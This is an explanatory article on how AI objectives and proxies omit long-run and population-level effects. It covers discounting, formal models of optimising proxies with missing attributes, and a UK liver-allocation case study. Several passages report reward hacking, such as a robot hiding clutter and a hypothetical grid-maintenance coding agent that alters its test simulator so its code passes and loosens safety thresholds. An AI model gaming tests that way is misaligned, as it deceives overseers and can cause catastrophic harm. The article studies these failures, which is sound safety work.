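# How simplified objectives in AI systems leave out long-run and population-level effects

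## What an objective is and what it can leave out

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by maximizing or minimizing a quantity, such as a score, a reward or the error of a prediction. That quantity is the system's objective. People usually want several things from a system at once, some of them years away and some hard to quantify, so designers settle for a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, clicks can stand in for interest and exam marks for learning. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) restates an earlier argument that this happens because goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue, and machine learning is especially good at pursuing them.

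Simplifying an objective is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when the objective leaves out a consequence that matters to people. Such a consequence, called an omitted effect, can get worse for years while every metric the operators monitor improves.

### Objectives in three kinds of system

The simplest objective is a formula that ranks people. For example, a housing office gives each applicant points for certain facts, adds them up and serves the applicant with the highest total first. The choice of points determines the objective. If the office awards points for months of waiting and none for overcrowding, a family of six in one room stays low on the list even when the clerks add the points correctly.

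The builders of a predictive model collect past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that people did or did not repay, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average error as small as they can. In symbols, they minimise $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, where $\ell$ is the error (the "loss") on a case $z$ and $D$ is the distribution that the cases come from. This average does not include the effects of what a bank later does with the prediction.

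In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The agent observes the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It learns a sensible rule, called a policy, by trial and error. The reward doesn't count fuel use, so a policy that burns twice as much fuel for the same comfort scores just as well.

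No instrument measures the quality of a chat assistant's answers, so developers train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example. Asked who South Africa's president is, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer. From many such choices, a separate "reward model" learns to score answers. Under the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The score is a proxy for the rater's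 choice, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the answer.

### Horizon and discounting

The horizon is how far ahead consequences count. Within it, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives less weight to each further step, so that the agent maximises

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an effect 100 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{100}$, about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The weights of all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in this case. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this sum by its usual name, the effective horizon. The horizon is a rule of thumb, because if the same reward arrives at every step forever, 37% of the weighted total still comes after step 100. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the rewards beyond the horizon as very small,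 which is slightly too strong. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and an effect 100 steps away has less than three parts in 100,000 of the weight of an immediate one.

A step can be any length of time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a system with steps of a tenth of a second, for which $\gamma = 0.95$ means looking about two seconds ahead. Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience, because it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. But it is still part of the objective, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts it, and whoever sets $\gamma$ is deciding how much future rewards count.

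*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of how the discount factor $\gamma$ can change an agent's choice. An agent may take 10 now, or follow a path that pays 0, then 50, then −50. The path is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. Without discounting, the path is worth 0, so the agent takes the 10. A very short-sighted agent also takes the 10. But for $\gamma$ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72, the agent chooses the path, because the later loss is discounted more heavily than the gain. It ends up with a total of 0 instead of 10, so a somewhat longer horizon is not always better than a short one.

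Training on human ratings usually has the shortest horizon possible. Lambert explains that in the standard version, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Developers usually set the discount factor to $\gamma = 1$, which would give later rewards full weight, but the episode has no later steps. Some versions do span several turns. Ranking formulas can also have horizons. The UK's formula for offering donated livers counts benefit over only five years.

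### Static settings and feedback

In a static setting, people, resources and behaviour stay the same whatever the system does. Ordinary predictive modelling assumes a static setting because it treats the distribution $D$ as fixed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes how a bank can violate this assumption. The bank's model marks an applicant as high risk, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments help cause the default that the model predicted. This is an example of feedback, in which a system's outputs change the conditions or data it meets later. Feedback can also be beneficial. A hospital that acts on a warning of readmission may prevent the readmission, which makes the prediction wrong.

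Researchers represent feedback by replacing $D$ with $D(\theta)$, the data distribution once the model is in use. The expected loss on $D(\theta)$ is called the "performative risk", and *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) presents a way to reduce it without modelling how people will respond. Performative risk accounts for the model's effect on the data, but it still measures only prediction error. A lender could therefore achieve a low performative risk by driving away everyone whose repayment is hard to predict.

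### Four kinds of omission

Omitted effects fall into four groups, which overlap at the edges.

- Later effects arrive after the counting stops, or when their weight is close to nothing. A student who copies the answers hands in perfect homework tonight and fails the exam in June.
- Growth is the rate at which a resource, a skill or an economy expands. A farmer who sells the seed corn has a good autumn and nothing to plant in spring.
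- Supply responses are changes in how much people produce, donate or contribute because of how a system treats them. A café that pays its baker late saves money until the baker finds other customers.
- Changes in the population alter who is there afterwards. A restaurant's average rating goes up once its unhappiest customers stop coming.

Effects on growth also come later, but they compound. Something that grows at 2% a year instead of 3% is only about 1% smaller after one year, which a short trial could easily miss, but 39% smaller after fifty. Changes in the population are population-level effects, which are hard to see because they don't show up in any single decision.

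Several papers from 2026 describe much the same gaps in different terms. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, asks when consequences count under an objective (its "temporal horizon") and whose consequences count (its "relational boundary"). Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers of chat assistants treat what users like in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them and society over time, and that small effects on individuals can add up to changes in whole professions and communities. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the example of a tutoring system that appears helpful while it weakens long-term learning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) widens the scope to harms that arise between systems and institutions even when each system does exactly what its designers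 intended.

These are mostly arguments and syntheses. Chang's is a position paper with no experiments. Denton and colleagues draw on other people's studies and accept that training methods are not the only cause of the harms they list.

### Where omissions come from

Objectives often leave something out because the data don't cover it. Very few designers do this on purpose. A study that followed patients for five years has no information about the sixth, and neither does a formula fitted to that study. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call this an error of scope, in which the proxy covers only part of the relevant time or space. Their example is a city that measures traffic speed only on its highways and ends up pushing congestion into side streets.

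Objectives can also leave out effects by treating decisions as independent. Liu and colleagues note that many methods for training on human ratings handle every prompt as a separate draw. This makes the mathematics far easier, but it also means that training does not distinguish a person's thousandth conversation with an assistant from a stranger's first.

Designers may also treat the participants as fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses simulations and mathematical models to study personal assistants that follow their users' past preferences while society's norms are changing. The main risks it identifies are "value lock-in", where old views become harder to leave behind, and a loss of variety in norms across the population. Nobody has yet observed these effects in a real society.

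An average taken over the people present leaves out everyone else. Suppose a service has 100 subscribers, half of whom rate it 8 and half 4. The average is 6. If the second half cancel, the average rises to 8 and no longer reflects their ratings. Lenders have a similar problem because they learn about repayment only from applicants they accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a model retrained only on those cases can go wrong and lose its mathematical guarantee of settling down. In a stylised loan market in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), higher interest rates deter safer borrowers more than risky ones, so the pool gets riskier even though the relation between a borrower's characteristics and the chance of default never changes.

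### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Two other failures can look like an omission from outside.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward to raise the score without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, including agents that gamed the training signal and others that broke the intended limits of their environment. It also describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things under the table. The house is no tidier, so the robot's score is an inaccurate measure of tidiness. When an objective leaves something out, the measurement can still be perfectly accurate, as it is for the restaurant, whose remaining customers really are happier.

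Much of the literature uses the term "reward hacking" more loosely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes exploiting omissions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while it drains its battery. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because loopholes and omissions need different repairs. An engineer can close a loophole by fixing a sensor or a rule, but to repair an omission, someone has to decide that the missing effect matters, find a way to measure it and give it a weight in the objective.

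Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of learning in which the reward is right but the agent picks up a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent earned its reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. It learned to reach the end of the level instead, and still went there when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere.

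*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree-chopping experiment that is harder to classify. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. As its skill improved, it cleared nearly all of them, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The reward did cover the future, and sustainable chopping was the best policy under it, even though the agent's behavior makes it look as if the objective left out regrowth. The agent had learned to chop fast because, until the trees ran low, faster chopping had always earned more reward.

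Asking what a perfect optimiser of the objective, exactly as written, would do helps show whether a fault lies in the objective or in the learning. In the tree example, it would have spared some trees, so the fault was in the learning. The restaurant's objective is itself at fault, because a perfect optimiser of the average rating would still get rid of the unhappy customers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal badly and the system then misgeneralises it.

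### Why better optimisation does not cure an omission

A better optimiser finds actions that score higher, and an omitted effect has no influence on the score. Wang and Huang (2026) prove this formally in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, building on a 1991 result about employees by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which are evaluated. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort put into it, and only one is scored, at its true worth. The ideal split is half and half, but the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 99% at $\lambda = 0.9$.

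This shows only that the agent neglects the unscored quality. If the same agent has more effort to spend, that quality improves too, though it still gets less than its proper share. Showing that optimisation can leave people worse off than if it had never begun requires further conditions, which a theorem on missing terms supplies.

Experiments suggest that when agents are trained on a faulty proxy, more capable ones often, but not always, do worse on the true objective. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, a video game and insulin dosing. The true reward fell as the agents became more capable for five of the proxies, but not for the other four. For example, one proxy replaced commuting time with average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the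 average speed because the many cars already on the highway could move faster, but it left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

The people training a system may not notice what the objective leaves out. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that while a chat assistant is being trained, the reward model is the only measure of quality, so its scores rise whether or not the answers are improving, and only a separate test can show whether they are.

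More intelligent systems do tend to handle long time spans and affected bystanders better, so one could reasonably object that enough intelligence might fill the gaps by itself. Chang takes this objection seriously but replies that more optimisation doesn't give a system the authority to question a fixed objective. That seems right about the objective, but it doesn't seem to settle how the system will behave. Wang and Huang's model allows for an agent that has partly absorbed its designer's real aims, and the smaller $\lambda$ is, the less that agent neglects. Still, a system can know about an effect without giving it weight. A capable assistant can list the long-run harms of its own advice if asked, but a rater who scores the answer a minute later will reward the assistant for acting on that list only if the rater is thinking that far ahead.

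## A mathematical model of objectives with missing terms

An agent that neglects a quality missing from its objective can still make people better off if it improves other qualities enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when the harm from this neglect outweighs the gains.

### The model

In the model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something people value, and a utility function $U$ combines them into one number for how good the state is. Raising any attribute raises $U$. The agent maximises a proxy that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, and raising any of those $J$ raises the proxy.

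Resources are limited, so the model also requires each state $s$ to satisfy a constraint, $C(s) \le 0$. Since $C$ increases with every attribute, an agent that has used up its resources can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. From a given starting state, the agent gradually changes the world within the constraint, moving the proxy towards its highest possible value.

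Theorem 1 is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute ended above its lower bound, the agent could lower it a little without reducing the proxy and put the freed resources into an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

This result is more extreme than Wang and Huang's, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent has taken on none of its designer's aims. Even so, Theorem 1 does not show that optimisation does harm, because people may care very little about the attributes that end at their lower bounds, and the gains in other attributes may outweigh the losses.

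### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

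Suppose that all the lower bounds are 0, and that revenue and engagement quality start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at 5. Utility is then 16, and the squares add up to 68, which leaves some resources unused. If the agent uses the spare resources first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being, the values change as follows.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
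|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, which reaches 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, further gains in the proxy reduce diversity and well-being at an increasing rate. When all four attributes are at 5, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by about the same amount. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, the same gain reduces diversity by seven times as much. The last 0.14 increase in the proxy lowers utility by almost 2. Anyone who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement throughout.

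The omitted attributes could also be interpreted as long-run quantities, such as how many people will still be making videos in five years, or how far users will trust the site by then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves leave attributes out because they are hard to measure, and time in their model is only how long the agent has been optimising. The long-run interpretation works where serving the present uses up something the future needs, because the model's constraint eventually forces a trade-off between attributes. It works less well where short-run and long-run quantities can rise together.

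### When the losses have no limit

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a smaller example that makes Theorem 2 easier to follow. The two attributes are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and utility is $x + y$. The constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. If the lower bound on beauty is 0, the agent ends with beauty at 0 and both happiness and utility at about 4.25.

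If the lower bound on beauty is reduced to −10, the agent takes beauty down to −10, and utility ends at about −5.7. Happiness can never go above about 4.32, however much beauty the agent gives up, so a low enough bound on beauty makes the final utility arbitrarily low.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this happens for every proxy that omits an attribute. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must therefore either violate the resource constraint or bring utility below $u$. When the condition holds, for any $u$ there is a lower bound on an omitted attribute that is low enough for optimising the proxy to bring utility down to $u$ or below.

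The proof uses the same trade as before. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise one that the proxy includes, provided the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough to allow it. The proxy value is now higher than in any feasible state with utility of at least $u$, so the new state's utility must be below $u$.

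Compactness fails when a trade stays worthwhile however far it goes. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Giving up a unit of $x$ lets the agent gain a unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility. Optimisation can turn harmful only if further gains become less valuable or require larger sacrifices.

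The recommendation example cannot show unlimited losses. The square of well-being grows as well-being falls below 0, so pushing well-being to −3 would use up resources. The agent would therefore stop at 0 whatever the lower bound.

### Neth's objections and two other conditions

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, which compactness does not ensure. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, with lower bounds of 0. The example satisfies compactness, but the agent raises utility from 4 to 4.25.

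The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility can never fall below 0, for instance, then the set of feasible states with utility of at least 0 includes every feasible state. That set has no lower bound, so it isn't compact. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to map the utility $x + y$ into the range between 0 and 1. People still rank the states as they did before, and the agent still sacrifices all the beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

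Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the agent ends up in a state worse than the best feasible one. The happiness and beauty example meets this condition because the best feasible state has about 3.3 of each. So does the example of a university department that counts its publications, if its best possible research includes some significant papers.

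Minimal Balance allows the final state to be better than the present, as the start from 2 and 2 showed. Actual Balance rules this out by requiring that some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, utility is 6, and no feasible state without beauty has utility above 4.25, so maximising happiness must eventually leave people worse off. In the department, the condition holds if staff now publish some significant papers and no number of trivial ones could make up for losing them.

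Actual Balance, as Neth defines it, is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommendation system starts with a utility of 16. If either of the two omitted attributes, diversity or well-being, were at zero, the other three attributes could share the resources and reach about 17.3, so the condition fails. Utility still falls to 14.1, because the agent drives both omitted attributes to zero, while the condition applies to each one separately.

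Actual Balance also depends on the present state being tolerable. If an omitted attribute is already close to its lower bound, optimizing a crude proxy may do a lot of good while reducing that attribute only slightly.

Neth also measures the damage against both the best possible state and the starting state. In the recommendation example, the agent ends 5.9 units of utility below the best state and 1.9 below the starting one. It would be worth giving up at most 5.9 units to find out what people really value and maximise that instead.

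### Including an attribute at the wrong weight

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy is not always enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently than people would. In one hypothetical example, an agent runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy rewards both, but the agent scores highest on it by serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction altogether.

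Cross and colleagues consider all the feasible states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. For each of these states, however bad people think it is, some proxy that rewards every attribute leads the agent there. They state that this proves only that such proxies exist, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

The recommendation example suggests that a rough weight can still help a lot. If the proxy gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the agent stops at a utility of about 19. If it gives them a seventh of their proper weight, the agent stops at exactly 16, the utility it started with.

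Listing every attribute may be impractical. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent uses adds at least one attribute to check, and that some pairs of tools add another because they interact. If every pair does, an agent with 10 tools has 55 attributes to check and an agent with 100 tools has 5,050. A team that can check five attributes per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. The share of pairs that interact in a real system is an open question.

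### Updating the proxy

Developers can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that, at regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. (They also consider an agent that leaves omitted attributes untouched, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects.)

Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because an agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy. The only way to guarantee against a loss would be to switch the agent off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as raising the proxy requires. They also assume that the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and that it doesn't interfere when people change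 its objective.

People then need to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility a small amount of resources would add if the agent spent it on that attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

If the proxy includes the $J$ most sensitive attributes, small efficient improvements in it also improve utility. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.17 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.10 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy includes the two most sensitive attributes. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and people should stop the agent or change the proxy.

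A stronger version reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. Suppose the four attributes are at 8, 4, 4 and 2, for a utility of 18. Trading between the 8 and the 2 brings both to about 5.8 and raises utility to 19.7. Two more trades, each between a 5.8 and a 4, bring all four to 5 and raise utility to 20.

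Neth objects that this assumes away the reason for using a proxy. Any attribute might eventually have to enter the proxy, so people must be able to measure all of them, and also measure how utility responds to each one. To hold the remaining attributes constant, the agent has to track quantities that may have been left out because nobody could measure them. The proof also relies on compactness, which Neth rejects. The procedure is more useful as a reason to keep reviewing an objective than as a method to follow.

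### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". People start with the best proxy they can think of and watch whether life is getting better or worse overall. If it gets worse, they stop the agent and look for a better proxy. They don't need to measure any attribute or put a number on utility. The rule may never reach the best state, and things may get worse from the first step. But it prevents a long decline if people notice the decline when it begins.

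That is a serious weakness when harm arrives late. Suppose the recommendation system raises revenue and engagement quality by 0.5 a month, starting from 3, and people find out how good each month was four months afterwards. Utility peaks at 20 in month four. When people learn this in month eight, every report so far has shown an improvement, but actual utility has fallen to 16. They get the first bad report in month nine, when utility is 14.1 and the agent has nothing left to take.

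Neth also raises the problem of delay, and notes that utility can change for reasons other than the proxy. It may fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile competitor while the proxy is doing some good, and people who follow the rule would then stop a helpful system. Good luck in other areas can also hide the damage a proxy is doing.

Developers could instead stop optimising well before any decline appears. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI should have a limit of this kind because nobody can work out in advance where optimisation turns harmful. They draw on results about the gap between a proxy and the true goal. If extreme gaps are rarer than extremely good outcomes, choosing the outcomes that score highest on the proxy still tends to find good ones. If extreme gaps are more common, the highest scorers are mostly cases where the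 proxy is badly wrong, and more optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default because a complicated goal leaves so many ways for the gap to grow. This is a judgement, as the underlying results cover only particular families of probability distributions. Their argument also makes a limit hard to set, because nobody can say how large a safety margin has to be without knowing where harm begins.

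### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They study objectives that designers fix in advance and that depend only on the outcomes of an agent's actions.

One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests, which is reward hacking. Loosening the thresholds is closer to an omission from the objective, because it does reduce outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout, which the proxy doesn't measure.

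Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The first is the best result a policy can achieve without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot running on an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result when a highly capable agent pursues an objective chosen without that information. They expect the second to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target.

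The main theorem sets a minimum for the information a safe objective must contain. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe alternatives the agent needs in case it can't bring about its first choice. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-objective baseline (with an allowance for its variability) is 0.01, and the agent has on average at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. The minimum is then only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes.

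For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes and that there could be millions or billions of alternatives, which would make the information requirement prohibitive. But picking out any safe outcome, rather than describing a particular one in full, takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, and the theorem doesn't establish that they are. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be large.

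They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designer provides, optimising some proxy by a limited amount does better than the harmless baseline. The recommendation example follows the same pattern, with its best result at an intermediate amount of optimisation. The law doesn't identify the right amount, and Marklund and colleagues leave open how far continually updating the objective could avoid catastrophe.

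### What the models leave out

None of these models represents delay. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people see the whole state of the world at every check, and utility depends only on that state. The theorems also describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If operators replace a system after two years, it may never reach the harmful stage, or it may reach it in a week.

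Uncertainty is mostly missing as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limited human rationality and disagreement between people to future work. Neth suggests treating each attribute as an expected value, but this ignores whether several things are likely to go wrong at once. Marklund and colleagues do include a designer who doesn't know what the world is like, but their agent knows it completely.

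People in these models don't respond to the agent, either. Maier and colleagues note that recommendation systems change what their users do, but set this aside because the mathematics is still too preliminary. This is a large gap for supply responses and growth, which can change the resource constraint. If contributors leave the recommendation system and its resources shrink from 100 to 64, the best possible utility falls from 20 to 16. Even a perfect proxy adopted then could not exceed the system's utility on its first day.

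## Liver transplants in the UK: benefit counted for five years

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, introduced a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. For each patient waiting for a liver, it estimates how much longer they would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. The formula counts survival only up to five years, so it leaves out most of the benefit to a patient who might live another thirty years with a transplant.

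Livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. NHSBT expected the new system to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

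### How the score ranks patients

The score applies to livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria. Under NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), NHSBT first offers each liver to patients in immediate danger and several other priority groups. If none of them takes it, a random draw assigns it to one of two lists. Nine times in ten, it goes to the list for patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, which NHSBT ranks by the score. Otherwise it goes to the list for patients with less typical conditions, which is ranked by waiting time.

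A computer then picks out the patients with a suitable blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. It calculates each patient's score from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and type of disease, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next patient. (Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to a nearby centre, which chooses the recipient itself.)

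Two statistical models produce the score. One predicts survival on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other predicts survival after a transplant with this particular liver. A methods paper from November 2021, also called NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines the score as the difference between the two predictions over five years. If $S_T(t)$ and $S_W(t)$ are a patient's chances of being alive after $t$ years with a transplant and without one, then

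$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_T(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_W(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average time that such a patient would live within the next five years, which statisticians call a restricted mean survival time. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which replaces the five years with a horizon $L$ that someone has to choose in advance.

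The highest possible score is about 1,826 days, for a patient who would die at once without the liver and would certainly live five years with it. The cap gives full weight to every day in the first five years and none to any day after that, whereas a discount factor would reduce the weight of later years gradually.

### Why the counting stops at five years

In November 2013, a working group began looking for the system for allocating livers that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, it recommended ranking patients by benefit. The developers said they counted benefit for five years because they had follow-up data for that long but not for longer, as quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

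NHSBT built the original model of survival after a transplant from operations between 2006 and 2012, using records it took from its registry in July 2014. By then, only people who had received their livers before July 2009, halfway through the period, could have had five full years of follow-up.

The five-year limit became harder to justify later. NHSBT took a new set of transplant records in April 2021 to update the model. By then, at least ten years had passed since every operation between 2006 and early 2011, but NHSBT kept the limit.

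Data on survival without a transplant are scarcer. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so NHSBT has few records of how long people survive on the list after that. For the update, it took estimates of this longer-term survival from published studies and other registries.

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned through official channels that the cap would understate the benefit to younger patients, because people who die younger usually lose more years of life. The group added that a long wait could also deprive a young adult of a career or the chance of a family. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect, but they suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the difference between age groups would be. A 2024 paper about the score discussed the five-year cap as a limitation but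 did not mention its effect on younger patients.

### What the score predicts for younger and older patients

Attia and colleagues measured the age difference in a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. Seven patient groups later cited it in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The study began with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic values for the score's other inputs, then compared the predictions for two age groups.

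| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant, up to five years | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of the individual scores need not equal the difference between the two medians. The older patients score nearly twice as high in both rows.

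The two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. Both had a median of 56 on the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which rates severity from blood tests. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list. Some older patients could reach a benefit score that made an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

The study shows how the score would rank patients like these. It does not track who received a liver, but Attia and colleagues note that allocation shifted from younger to older patients after the scheme began.

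### How a longer horizon can reverse the ranking

The lifetimes in this example are invented and, for simplicity, known exactly. A 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one. A 35-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 years with one.

| Survival counted up to | Gain for the 65-year-old (years) | Gain for the 35-year-old (years) | Who gets the first offer |
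|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2 | The 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 9.3 | 7 | The 65-year-old |
| 15 years | 11.3 | 12 | The 35-year-old |
| 20 years | 11.3 | 17 | The 35-year-old |
| Whole lifetime | 11.3 | 27 | The 35-year-old |

With a five-year cap, the older patient comes first by 2.3 years. Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient comes first by 15.7 years.

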